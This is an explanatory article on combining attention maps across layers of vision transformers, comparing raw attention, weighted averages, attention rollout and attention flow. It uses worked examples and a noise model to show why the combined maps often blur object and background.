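# Combining attention maps across layers to explain transformers, and why the object is hard to separate from the background

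## What does an attention map show, and why combine several layers?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that most later work builds on. Information passes between the squares through attention, which computes a table of weights for how much each square's representation draws on every other. People who want to know why the network gave an image a certain label often lay some of these weights over the image as a heat map, with warm colours where the weights are large.

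An attention map is one kind of explanation map, which gives each patch or pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to a prediction. A network has many layers, each with its own weights, and the map from any single layer tends to be noisy. Combining the maps from several layers into one is meant to reduce this noise.

### One image through ViT-Base

ViT-Base is the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Take a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. The number of patches is the image area divided by the patch area:

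$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16 \cdot 16} = 196,$$

a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 · 16 · 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector that also happens to have 768 entries. The model adds a learned position vector to each, because otherwise the patches would form an unordered bag. The result is a patch token, the vector that stands for one square of the image.

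Another token, written [CLS] for "classification", is added to the 196. It starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image, so it initially contains no information about the picture. After the last layer, the network computes the class from the [CLS] vector alone, so any information in the image that influences the class must have reached that vector by then.

In between, the 197 tokens pass through the 12 layers. Writing $\mathbf{z}_\ell$ for the table of all token vectors after layer $\ell$, each layer performs two steps:

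$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell.$$

LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector. MSA is multi-head self-attention. MLP is the feed-forward sublayer, a two-layer network (3,072 units wide in ViT-Base) that processes each token separately. The terms after the plus signs are the residual connections. Each sublayer adds its output to its input, so a token's earlier content carries over. Only the attention step moves information between tokens, which is largely why its weights seem the natural thing to plot.

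### The attention matrix and its rows

Each layer of ViT-Base runs 12 attention computations in parallel, the heads. A head derives three shorter vectors of 64 entries from each token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, they give

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

The entry of $QK^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The softmax exponentiates the entries and divides each by the sum of its row. The resulting attention matrix $A$ has 197 by 197 positive weights, and each row sums to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of all 197 value vectors, weighted by row $i$. If a head spread its attention evenly, every entry would be 1/197, about 0.005.

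The whole network computes 144 such matrices for one image, containing around 5.6 million weights in total. Nearly all of what follows is about reducing these weights to 196 numbers that a person can look at.

A large attention weight is weaker evidence of a token's importance than it seems. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the weights come from queries and keys alone, so a map of them leaves out the values, which are what the head passes on, and every other part of the network. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) also proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a sequence has more tokens than a head has dimensions, different attention weights can give exactly the same output. Their examples were texts, but ViT-Base also meets the condition, with 197 tokens and 64 dimensions per head. By their bound, the weights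 in a row can shift in at least 132 independent directions, while staying positive and summing to 1, without changing the head's output. The model still computes one definite matrix, but some of the pattern in it may have no effect.

### From one row to a heat map

Since the class depends on the final [CLS] vector, the usual choice is the [CLS] row of the last layer. (In that layer it is in fact the only row that can affect the class, because the network never uses the other tokens' final vectors for classification.) The common name for this map is raw attention, and the steps are short:

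1. Take the [CLS] row from each of the 12 heads and average the 12 rows.
2. Drop the entry for the weight that [CLS] gives to itself. Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, then rescale the remaining 196 entries so that they sum to 1.
3. Arrange the 196 numbers in the 14 by 14 grid of the patches.
4. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, which Chefer and colleagues do by bilinear interpolation, and lay it over the photograph.

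The smooth blobs in published heat maps come from the last step, which enlarges the map to the size of the image. The map still contains only 196 numbers, so it cannot follow an outline more closely than about 16 pixels. Larger patches make the map coarser. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a paper on training agents to avoid collisions, enlarges a 7 by 7 grid to the same 224 by 224 pixels.

Some uses of an attention map require labelling each patch as foreground or background. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) follow a standard method and label patches that score above the map's mean as foreground and the rest as background. Checking these labels requires an independent standard, which human annotators provide. From here on, foreground means the pixels inside the mask or box that an annotator drew around the labelled object, and background means all other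 pixels.

None of the four steps depends on a class, so raw attention is class-agnostic. The map is the same whether one wants to explain why the model answered "dog" or find the evidence for "cat".

### Why one layer may not be enough

Heads often disagree, and so do layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head reaches, by averaging the distance from a patch to all other patches with the attention weights as weights. In the lower layers the heads varied widely, some covering much of the image and others only a small neighbourhood. In the second half of the network most heads reached widely. Heads differ in content too. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced a method called DINO for training on images without labels, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021)

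 shows different heads picking out different regions of one picture, such as partly hidden bushes or a small flag. Niu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *R-Cut*, regard these differences as the main source of noise in raw attention, since an average over heads that point to different places points nowhere in particular.

But how much the heads disagree depends on the model. Nozawa and colleagues find that in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, the last-layer heads are often too alike, and most of them concentrate on the centre of the image. Averaging such heads does little harm, but it also adds little.

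Differences between layers follow more of a pattern. *Shallow to Deep* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, describes how [CLS] attention changes with depth. In layer 3 it is chaotic and often falls on edges and padding. In layer 9 it rests consistently on objects, and by layer 15 it has converged on a few "hub" tokens. The paper also finds that attention reaches unexpectedly far in the first layers, then contracts, then spreads again, whereas Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw its reach increase steadily with depth.

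The quality of the last layer's map also depends on how the model was trained. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured the overlap between [CLS] attention and salient objects at every layer, using the best head in each. In the late layers, overlap was much lower for models trained on labels and for CLIP, which is trained on image-caption pairs, than for self-supervised models. The gap was smaller in the early-to-middle layers. The last layer is the conventional choice, but it may be a poor one for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images.

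The other reason to look beyond one layer is that attention mixes information between tokens. After the first attention step, the vector at a patch's position also contains information from other patches, and each further layer mixes in more. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that [CLS] gives 10% of its last-layer attention to a patch of sky beside a bird, and that the vector at that position now derives 30% from the sky patch and 50% from patches of the bird. The heat map assigns the full 10% to the sky patch, although more of what [CLS] picked up there came from the bird.

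Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, the 12-layer language model on which ViT-Base's dimensions are based. They computed how sensitive each hidden vector is to each input token, as a share of the vector's total sensitivity. The median share for the token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed most in 30% of cases. So attention in a late layer connects vectors that each mix information from several tokens, and a line drawn from one word to another (or a colour on one patch) misdescribes it.

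However, mixing does not erase a token's identity. In the same experiments, a learned linear map followed by a nearest-neighbour search recovered the original token from 93% of the last-layer vectors. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) also finds a low rate of mixing and suggests that it happens gradually. The mechanism is the same for image patches, but these percentages were measured on sentences and may be different for patches.

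Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how this affects raw attention as an explanation. They trained a small 6-layer text transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They then blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between those effects and the [CLS] attention was 0.69 in layer 1, 0.10 in layer 2, slightly negative in layers 3 and 4, and 0.29 in layer 6, and it varied widely between sentences. They attribute the drop to mixing, but the experiment shows only the mismatch, not its cause.

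The last layer's row also shows only what [CLS] collected at layer 12. The final [CLS] vector still contains what it collected at layers 1 to 11, because residual connections add each layer's output to the existing vector.

### The complaint about combined maps

The simplest way to combine the layers' maps is to average them, but Chefer and colleagues argue that this blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles. Abnar and Zuidema instead proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices together to trace the weights back to the input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the heat maps in their paper. More recently, *A Light Bilevel Refinement Aligns Self-Supervised Representations for Stronger Task-Specific Learning* (2026) applied it to obtain one map for a whole model.

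Niu and colleagues accept that rollout reduces the noise of raw attention to some extent, but say it "often struggles to distinguish between true foreground and background regions". They make the same criticism of what they call a linear combination of attentions, which they also credit to Abnar and Zuidema. That label is imprecise. Abnar and Zuidema assume that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, but they calculate the result with a matrix product, which is different from a weighted sum of maps.

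Niu and colleagues make the complaint while motivating a rival method, and they give no measurement for it in those passages. Chefer and colleagues, who were also proposing an alternative, had already written that rollout seems to improve on a single layer but often highlights irrelevant tokens.

An attention map can highlight background in two ways. It may highlight patches that belong to no object, such as grass or sky, or it may highlight a second object. For example, a class-agnostic map can highlight both a dog and a cat, and if the label is "dog", the cat counts as background.

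Chefer and colleagues note that it is unclear whether an explanation should cover all the pixels of the object or only the few places that lead the model to choose the label. If a model recognises boats partly by the water around them, a map that highlights water matches a human-drawn outline of the boat poorly but may still be faithful, meaning it agrees with what the model's output depends on.

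## How are attention maps combined across layers?

The methods below all start from one attention matrix per layer, averaged over the heads. $A_\ell$ is the matrix for layer $\ell$, with layers numbered from $\ell = 1$ at the input to $\ell = L$ at the output, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The methods differ in which entries they use and in what they assume about the path from one layer to the next.

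### The weighted sum of maps

Take the [CLS] row $a_\ell$ of each layer, choose non-negative weights $w_\ell$ that add up to 1, and sum:

$$m = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\, a_\ell .$$

The plain average sets every $w_\ell$ to $1/L$. Raw attention is the special case in which the last layer has weight 1 and the others 0. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) takes a middle course and adds up maps from the later layers only, on the view that information about the class concentrates there. (Its maps also use value vectors and gradients, so they are not pure attention.)

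A weighted sum uses only the [CLS] row of each attention matrix. In ViT-Base, it ignores the other 196 rows, which describe how patches draw on one another. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which trains vision transformers to match human attention, objects to this, arguing that averaging over layers treats each layer independently and so may misrepresent how information accumulates on its way to [CLS].

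Non-negative weights also can't raise the ratio of the total score on the object to the total score on the background above that of the best layer. The ratio for the weighted sum always lies between the lowest and highest ratios among the layers. If the highest is 3 to 1, no choice of weights will give 4 to 1. A sum may still be useful, because the best layer may differ from image to image.

### Attention rollout

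Rollout brings in the patch rows. Abnar and Zuidema start from the residual connection. If $V_{\ell-1}$ is the table of token vectors that enters layer $\ell$, they write the result of the attention step as

$$V_\ell = V_{\ell-1} + A_\ell V_{\ell-1} = (I + A_\ell)\,V_{\ell-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $I + A_\ell$ sums to 2, so they halve it, and rollout is the product over all layers:

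$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A_\ell), \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1 .$$

The [CLS] row of $R$, without the entry for [CLS] itself, gives the heat map.

The reason for multiplying is easiest to see in a graph. Draw a node for every token at every level, from the input up to the output of layer $L$, and connect each node to all nodes one level below. The weight on an edge is the matrix entry, which Abnar and Zuidema read as the proportion of information that passes along it. If 30% of [CLS] comes from a certain patch position, and 20% of the vector at that position comes from a second patch one layer earlier, then this path credits the second patch with 6%. Other paths lead to the same patch, so one adds them all up. For two layers the sum is

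$$(\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1)_{ij} = \sum_k (\hat{A}_2)_{ik}(\hat{A}_1)_{kj},$$

which is ordinary matrix multiplication. In ViT-Base more than $10^{25}$ paths connect the final [CLS] vector to any one input patch, and the matrix product sums over them without listing any. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), a paper on language models, has the same identity as a lemma, in an argument that bounds how strongly an early token can affect a later one.

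The rows of each factor sum to 1, so the rows of $R$ do too, and the scores are shares of a fixed total.

Rollout simplifies the real computation quite heavily. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving out constant terms, the attention step is

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} A_{\ell,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})\,W_{\ell,h},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W_{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value map with the output map that follows it. Rollout drops the normalisation and all the $W_{\ell,h}$, replaces the separate heads by their average, and skips the MLP sublayer. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list much the same omissions. They use rollout only to describe how attention passes weight between tokens, and warn against reading its scores as causal effects or as a faithful account of the whole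 model.

The factor ½ is also a convention. It gives a token's old vector and the attention output equal weight in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* weights them unequally in its derivation, dividing the attention part by a constant tied to the layer's normalisation. The low rate of mixing reported for masked language models also suggests that half may be too much weight for attention.

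### What "linear" refers to

Niu and colleagues' wording blurs the difference between rollout and a weighted sum, as does the documentation of InterpretDL, a software library for explaining neural networks. The documentation describes rollout as assuming "that attentions can be linearly combined", but the code below that description multiplies matrices.

Each step is linear because a token's new content is a weighted average of the tokens' old contents. Applying the steps in sequence multiplies their matrices, so the result is linear in any single $A_\ell$ with the others fixed, but not in all of them at once.

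If [CLS] gives a patch zero attention in every layer, every weighted sum scores that patch zero. Rollout may still give it weight, because [CLS] can read from a second patch that itself read from the first. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) measured this effect in a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. The model keeps only the largest attention weights in each layer and sets the rest to zero. About 48% of the weight that rollout placed between different tokens went to connections that had been masked out in this way.

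The linearity assumption is only partly right. Given the attention matrix, the attention operation is a linear map of the value vectors. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, call such a map "dynamic linear", meaning that its matrix depends on the input. But the normalisation, the MLP and the softmax that produces the matrix are all non-linear, which is why Chefer and colleagues object that attentions combine non-linearly from layer to layer.

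One can make the assumption true by building a different network. Böhle and colleagues redesigned every component, including the value maps, the MLPs and the classifier, so that each computes an input-dependent linear map. For a given image $x$ the whole model then reduces to a single matrix:

$$y(x) = W^{\text{Class}}(x)\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(W^{\text{MLP}}_\ell(x)\,W^{\text{Att}}_\ell(x)\bigr)\,W^{\text{Tokens}}(x)\,x .$$

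This product has the same form as rollout and is exact, but it needs a matrix for every component. Rollout is not exact for an ordinary vision transformer.

### Where rollout's weight comes from

Multiplying out the product shows how far rollout is from an average of layers. Each factor offers a choice between $I$ (skip this layer's attention) and $A_\ell$ (go through it), so the product has one term for every subset $S$ of the layers:

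$$R = 2^{-L}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\ldots,L\}}\;\prod_{\ell \in S} A_\ell ,$$

with later layers on the left, and $I$ for the empty subset. For two layers this is $\tfrac14(I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1)$.

Every term is a matrix whose rows sum to 1, so every subset contributes exactly $2^{-L}$ of a row's total weight. With $L = 12$ there are 4,096 subsets, and one can simply count them:

| Attention layers on the path | Subsets | Share of the row's weight |
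| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 12 | 0.3% |
| 2–3 | 286 | 7.0% |
| 4–8 | 3,498 | 85.4% |
| 9–12 | 299 | 7.3% |

The 12 subsets in the second row are the single-layer maps that people usually look at. Rollout includes their average, but with a weight of 12/4096. About 85% of the weight is on subsets of four to eight attention layers.

These shares are the same for every image and every 12-layer model, trained or not, because they follow from the factor ½ alone. They cover the whole row, including the weight on [CLS], which the heat map leaves out. A token can attend to itself, so a path through six attention layers may have changed position fewer than six times. Training and the image determine where each term puts its weight. A map built mostly from long products depends heavily on how patches attend to other patches. Long products can also have nearly identical rows, which matters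 later for telling the object from the background.

The shares of the weight change with depth. In a 6-layer model like Abnar and Zuidema's text transformer, the single-layer terms carry 6/64 of the weight, about 9%. Impressions of rollout from a shallow model may therefore not hold for a deep one.

### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a second method on the same graph. Attention flow treats the edge weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, where rollout treats them as proportions. The score of an input token $j$ is the largest amount that could flow from the final [CLS] node down to $j$:

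$$\phi_j = \max_f \sum_{k} f\bigl([\mathrm{CLS}]_L \to k_{L-1}\bigr),$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens one level down, subject to two rules. The flow on each edge must lie between zero and the edge's capacity, which is the corresponding entry of $\hat{A}_\ell$. And at every node except the source [CLS] and the target $j$, as much must flow out as flows in.

A single path can carry no more than its smallest edge weight. An edge of 0.5 followed by one of 0.2 contributes 0.2 to flow, whereas rollout multiplies them to get 0.1. Because paths may share edges, adding up the limits of all paths could exceed the capacity of a shared edge, so finding the maximum total flow requires an optimisation algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema describe flow as the looser of the two methods, since it measures the most that could have reached [CLS] from a token. They found that flow spreads weight over a set of strongly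 attended tokens, while rollout concentrates it more.

Flow solves a separate maximisation for each token, so two tokens can both use the full capacity of the same edge. The scores can therefore add up to more than 1, which means they are not shares of a total.

Running a single maximisation for all input tokens together could save work, but the amount of flow arriving at each token may not be unique. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) shows that infinitely many routings can achieve the same maximum total, and that they may give the tokens different amounts. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solved the same problem twice, the second time with every edge reversed, they got the same total but different routes for every combination of depth and number of tokens they tried. They add a penalty term that leaves only one optimal routing. Running a separate maximisation for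 each token avoids the problem because the token's score is the maximum itself, which is unique.

### Three tokens and two layers

A small example shows how much the methods can disagree. Take a network with two layers and three tokens: [CLS], one object patch F and one background patch B. The attention matrix of layer 1, with rows and columns in that order, is

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

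and the [CLS] row of layer 2 is $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$. I.e. the object patch draws half of its layer-1 attention from the background, while the background patch draws only a fifth from the object. The last layer favours F over B by 3 to 1.

For rollout, halve and add the identity. The [CLS] row of $\hat{A}_2$ becomes $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$, and the rows of $\hat{A}_1$ become $(0.6,\ 0.15,\ 0.25)$, $(0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25)$ and $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. Then

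$$R_{\mathrm{F}} = 0.6\cdot 0.15 + 0.3\cdot 0.75 + 0.1\cdot 0.1 = 0.325,$$
$$R_{\mathrm{B}} = 0.6\cdot 0.25 + 0.3\cdot 0.25 + 0.1\cdot 0.9 = 0.315 .$$

The remaining 0.36 ends on [CLS]. To compute flow, we replace each product with the smaller of its two numbers, which is enough here because no two paths to the same patch share an edge. The flow is $0.15 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.55$ for F and $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.60$ for B.

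| Map | F | B | F ÷ B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1 alone | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2 alone (raw attention) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.325 | 0.315 | 1.03 |
| Attention flow | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The average weakens the preference for the object, rollout nearly removes it, and flow reverses it. Rollout loses the contrast in the $A_2A_1$ term of the subset expansion, whose [CLS] row is $(0.04,\ 0.40,\ 0.56)$. This term gives more weight to the background than to the object, even though [CLS] attended mostly to the object in layer 2, because the object patch had already taken in a good deal of background in layer 1.

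Under rollout's assumptions, tracing the vector at F back to B is correct, because the vector derives partly from B and the method is meant to trace such origins. Attention weights cannot show whether the background content carried from B to F affected the predicted class.

These numbers were chosen to illustrate the effect, and with other matrices rollout sharpens the contrast. Let both [CLS] rows be $(0.2,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$, and let the patches attend mostly to the object in layer 1, with rows $(0,\ 0.9,\ 0.1)$ for F and $(0,\ 0.8,\ 0.2)$ for B. The ratio of F to B is now 3 to 1 in each layer, and therefore in every weighted sum. Rollout gives 0.505 to 0.135, or about 3.7 to 1, which is higher than any weighted sum can give. The algebra alone therefore can't determine whether rollout will help or hurt. That depends on whether object patches attend more to the background or the reverse, and only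 measurements on trained models can show which is typical.

### What the methods cost

Once the network has run, a weighted sum needs only about $L \cdot n$ multiplications, a negligible amount. For rollout, Abnar and Zuidema state a complexity of $O(d\,n^2)$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. This matches computing only the [CLS] row, by taking that row from the last layer and multiplying it by each earlier layer's matrix in turn. For ViT-Base, that is about 466,000 multiplications. Multiplying the full matrices by the textbook method, as published code usually does, takes on the order of $d\,n^3$ operations, about 84 million here. Even this is small compared with the 17.6 billion multiply-and-add operations that Im and colleagues list for running one image through DeiT-Base, a vision transformer of the same size.

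Attention flow has a stated complexity of $O(d^2 n^4)$, the square of rollout's, which is about $2 \times 10^{11}$ for $d = 12$ and $n = 197$. This bound describes growth, not running time, but the growth is a problem for images because halving the side of the patches makes four times as many of them. That multiplies the bound for rollout by about 16 and the bound for flow by about 250.

Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason, and it is still used much less than rollout in work on images. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that their version of flow ran about as fast as other explanation methods, but they tested it on text classification. They also note that the running time grows with the number of tokens and that such optimisation problems generally do not run in parallel.

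### Variants in published code

Two programs that both claim to compute attention rollout may do slightly different things. The most visible difference is harmless. Chefer and colleagues and Im and colleagues write the factors as $I + A_\ell$, without the ½. PyHealth, a library for models of health data, computes $\tfrac12(I + A_\ell)$, and InterpretDL adds the identity and then divides each row by its sum. For standard attention all of these give the same map. Leaving out the ½ multiplies every score in a 12-layer model by 4,096, and rescaling the map removes the factor. (Chefer and colleagues also write the product in the opposite order, but only because they number the layers from the output.)

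Renormalisation matters when the rows of $A_\ell$ no longer sum to 1, for instance because someone has set small weights to zero. If a token's row sums to 0.6, halving gives a row of $\hat{A}_\ell$ that sums to 0.8, so every path through this token loses a fifth of its weight. Dividing by the row sum restores the total to 1, and the identity then makes up 62.5% of it. Tokens lose different amounts, so the two programs can produce maps that differ in more than scale. According to a comment in the PyHealth code, its version depends on unmodified softmax weights.

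A choice with larger effects is the layer at which the product starts. InterpretDL has a setting for it, with all layers as the default, while PyHealth always uses them all. Im and colleagues let the user pick a first and a last layer:

$$R = \hat{A}_{L_e}\,\hat{A}_{L_e-1}\cdots\hat{A}_{L_s},$$

and use layers 7 to 12 of DeiT-Tiny, a small 12-layer model. Starting at layer 7 means treating the vector at each position after layer 6 as if it still stood for its own patch, and ignoring whatever mixing came before. In return the paths are shorter, and the share of the single-layer terms rises from 0.3% to 9%. If the product starts and ends at the last layer, the only factor is $\tfrac12(I + A_L)$. The identity then affects only the entry that [CLS] has for itself, so after rescaling the map is exactly raw attention. The start layer therefore acts as a dial between raw attention and full rollout.

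Some models have no [CLS] row to read. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does not apply rollout to Swin, a transformer whose patches attend only within local windows. Swin classifies from an average over its final patch vectors, and its windowed matrices do not describe paths across the whole image. Biccari and colleagues use a model that also averages its final vectors but has full attention. They take the column sums of $R$, which amounts to averaging over all rows.

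The final rescaling before a heat map is displayed can also mislead readers. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* rescales each rollout map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the first three-token example, this would turn 0.325 and 0.315 into 1 and 0, so the object and background would look perfectly separated even though their scores differ by 3%.

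## When does combining layers reduce noise?

Averaging cancels errors that differ from layer to layer and keeps errors that the layers share. So whether a combined map is cleaner than a single layer's map depends largely on how similar the layers' errors are.

### A model of the average

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the score that layer $\ell$ gives to patch $i$ is

$$a_\ell(i) = s(i) + b(i) + \varepsilon_\ell(i).$$

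Here $s$ is the object signal, which is positive on the object and zero elsewhere. The term $b$ is an error that every layer shares, such as extra attention to one patch of sky, and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is noise that varies between layers and averages zero. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$ in each layer and correlation $\rho$ between any two layers. The variance of the average over $L$ layers then has $L$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $L(L-1)$ cross terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $L^2$:

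$$\frac{L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)\rho\sigma^2}{L^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}\right).$$

For $\rho = 0.3$ and $L = 12$ this gives $0.36\,\sigma^2$, about the same as averaging three independent maps. Doubling the number of layers to 24 only lowers it to $0.33\,\sigma^2$, and no number of layers brings it below $0.3\,\sigma^2$.

Averaging layers doesn't change the shared error $b$, so reducing the noise around it can make the map more stable but wrong more often. Suppose an object patch has a signal of 1.0, a background patch has a shared error of 1.2, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and independent between the two patches. The background patch outscores the object patch in 61% of single-layer maps. This rises to 68% in averages of 12 layers with $\rho = 0.3$, and to 84% if the layers are independent.

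*SPOT* (Schlesinger, Farzam and colleagues, 2025), a method that saves computation by discarding unimportant patches, justifies combining layers with nearly the same model, but without $b$. It assumes that the noise is only weakly correlated between layers and obtains a variance of $\sigma^2/L$. With 12 layers and a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be more than four times as large.

### How alike are the layers of trained models?

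Neighbouring layers often have very similar attention maps. *Skip-Attention* (Venkataramanan, Ghodrati et al., 2023) compared the head-averaged [CLS] maps of adjacent layers in ViT-Tiny, a smaller relative of ViT-Base, and found cosine similarities as high as 0.97, where 1 means that the maps differ only in scale. Averaging two equally strong maps this similar produces a map with a similarity of 0.99 to each of them, so it achieves practically nothing. On the ImageNet validation images, a related measure of similarity was high from layer 3 through layer 10.

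Attention maps repeat more across layers in deeper models. In *DeepViT*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained a 32-layer vision transformer and compared how much each token contributed to all the others in different layers. After layer 17, more than 90% of these attention patterns were above the similarity threshold. In 12-layer models, fewer layers had similar maps when the token vectors were wider. Heads within one layer of the 32-layer model were much less alike, with similarities below 30%, so averaging over heads would change the map more than averaging over late layers.

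That contrast may not hold for other models. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a substantial fraction of the heads in models like DINOv2 as duplicated or inactive for any specific task. An average counts a duplicated head twice, even though the duplicate adds no independent information. The similarity between layers also depends on training as well as architecture. *The Principle of Diversity* (2022) lowered it in DeiT-Small, a 12-layer model, by training for diversity.

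None of these similarities measures the $\rho$ of the model above, because two maps can be similar when both show the object, when both contain the same error, or when their noise is correlated. Estimating $\rho$ would require knowing the true signal. Cosine similarity is also high for unrelated maps because attention weights are all positive. It is around 0.5 for two unrelated maps whose weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean.

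The correlation between whole maps limits how much averaging can remove. If every pair of layers has correlation $r$ and every map has the same variance across patches, the average of $L$ maps keeps a fraction $r + (1-r)/L$ of that variance. With 12 layers, averaging removes only 9% of the variance if $r = 0.9$, and 64% if $r = 0.3$. In either case, some of the variance removed may be signal that only a few layers contained, rather than noise.

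### Errors that the average keeps

In *HERO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that layers share errors. They compared [CLS] maps across the layers of two CLIP image encoders and found two groups of layers in each. In the 24-layer model, the maps from layers 1–12 resembled one another, as did those from layers 13–24, but the two groups were much less similar to each other. In the maps for two photographs, attention moved onto the main objects in the early-to-middle layers, began to spread out near the midpoint, and then collapsed onto a few background patches, where it mostly stayed until the last layer.

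Averaging layers 13–24 of that model would therefore produce a very consistent map of the wrong patches. Averaging all 24 layers may not help much either, because each layer's attention sums to the same total. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the late layers put half of their attention on 5 background patches, or 0.1 each, and the early layers spread half of theirs over 100 object patches, or 0.005 each. If neither group puts any attention on the other's patches, the background patches score 20 times as much as the object patches in the plain average.

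It is unclear how general this collapse is. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the head-averaged maps of a ViT-Base CLIP model located objects better towards the last layer. However, its score uses the best threshold for turning a map into boxes, and may be less sensitive to a few very bright background patches.

Some errors recur across images as well. *Speed-up of Vision Transformer Models by Attention-aware Token Filtering* (2025) found that certain regions receive high attention in almost every image in the first layer of SigLIP, another image encoder trained with captions. ViT-Base and DeiT showed the same tendency less sharply, and the highlighted regions in SigLIP's deeper layers varied from image to image. A plain average of 12 layers shrinks an error confined to layer 1 to a twelfth of its size, but it does not shrink an error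 that appears at the same position in every layer.

In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the model attended to the same set of tokens in many images. To correct for this, the paper computes each layer's average map over the whole dataset and subtracts it from each image's map. This removes what is constant across images, which averaging over layers can't do. It would not remove the collapse in CLIP if the favoured background patches differ from image to image. And if the objects in a dataset are usually near the centre, subtracting the average map also removes some real signal.

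### When only some layers contain the signal

The model above also assumes that every layer has the same object signal. Chefer and colleagues object to plain averaging essentially because they think this is false. They say that deeper layers are more semantic and that each token accumulates more context every time attention runs. Sago and Hotta (2024), in *Vision Transformer Interpretability via Prediction of Image Reflected Relevance Among Tokens*, also object that simple averaging often weakens the signal, but their experiments don't include a plain average.

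*Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a picture of a dog to show how layers can have different roles. In DeiT-Base, layers 1 and 2 covered the dog and its surroundings, layers 4 to 6 the body, layers 7 to 9 details of its clothing, and layers 11 and 12 the face. Only neighbouring layers were redundant with each other. Averaging all the layers would cover the whole dog and some of the surroundings, but would not show that the last layers focused on the face.

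The model can express the objection as a condition. If only $k$ of the $L$ layers contain the signal, averaging reduces it to $k/L$ of its strength. Leaving the shared error aside, the average has a better ratio of signal to noise than one good layer only if

$$\frac{k}{L} > \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{L}}.$$

Averaging 12 layers helps only if at least 4 of them contain the signal when the noise is independent, or at least 8 when the noise has a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ between layers. Someone who knew which layers contained the signal could average only those.

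*There is More to Attention* (2025) similarly argues that some heads produce nearly flat maps, and that averaging these in, as rollout does, dilutes strong signals from the other heads. This is less serious for a plain average, because a perfectly flat map adds the same amount to every patch. That leaves the patches' order unchanged, and rescaling the result from 0 to 1 removes the effect completely. But rollout multiplies the averaged matrices, so a flat component in a late layer passes weight to whichever patches the other tokens attended to in earlier layers, which can change the order.

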